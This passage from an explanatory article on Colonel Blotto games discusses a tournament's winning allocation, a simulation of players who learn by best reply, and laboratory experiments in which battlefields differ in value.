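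The scores are a better test, because in any equilibrium all the allocations a player uses earn the same on average. In the tournament, the groups' average scores ranged from 1.73 to 3.15, so the participants as a whole were not close to any equilibrium.

The winning allocation was three bids of 31, one of 23 and two of 2. Against an opponent whose bids are uniform between 0 and 40, it would earn 2.93, no more than the equal split. It won because other players preferred certain numbers. About 15% of all bids were 30, which a bid of 31 just beats. A bid of 2 beat the 18% of students' bids that were 0 or 1, but it would win only 5% of the time against the uniform bids.

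Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski also simulated players who learn. In each of 50 million rounds, a player chose the best reply to everything the opponent had done so far. To make this manageable, they ignored the order of the battlefields, which left 436,140 possible allocations. The equal split became the most frequent choice, as it was in the tournament. Ignoring order, eight of the nine most popular allocations in the tournament were among the 30 most frequent in the simulation, all except sending everything to one battlefield.

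### Battlefields of different value

Experiments with unequal values have mostly used the lottery rule. When both players value the battlefields the same way, the only equilibrium under this rule is for each player to divide their budget in proportion to those values, so a battlefield worth 40% of the total value should receive 40% of each budget.

In *Focality and Asymmetry in Multi-battle Contests*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and colleagues (2016) tested whether people play as predicted with four battlefields. Players did so when all four were alike. When one was worth more, they gave it more than its proportional share, and when one was worth less, they gave it too little. The results were similar with unequal budgets. Players also bid too much on a battlefield that differed only in colour, but this effect was weaker.

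Duffy and Matros, in *Stochastic Asymmetric Blotto Games*, also ran experiments with lotteries and unequal values. Chowdhury and colleagues say the results match the theory qualitatively but not quantitatively.

These experiments show that people can exaggerate differences in value even when the best allocation is simply proportional to value. They do not test the earlier sections' equilibria for unequal values, in which the higher bid always wins and players must randomise.
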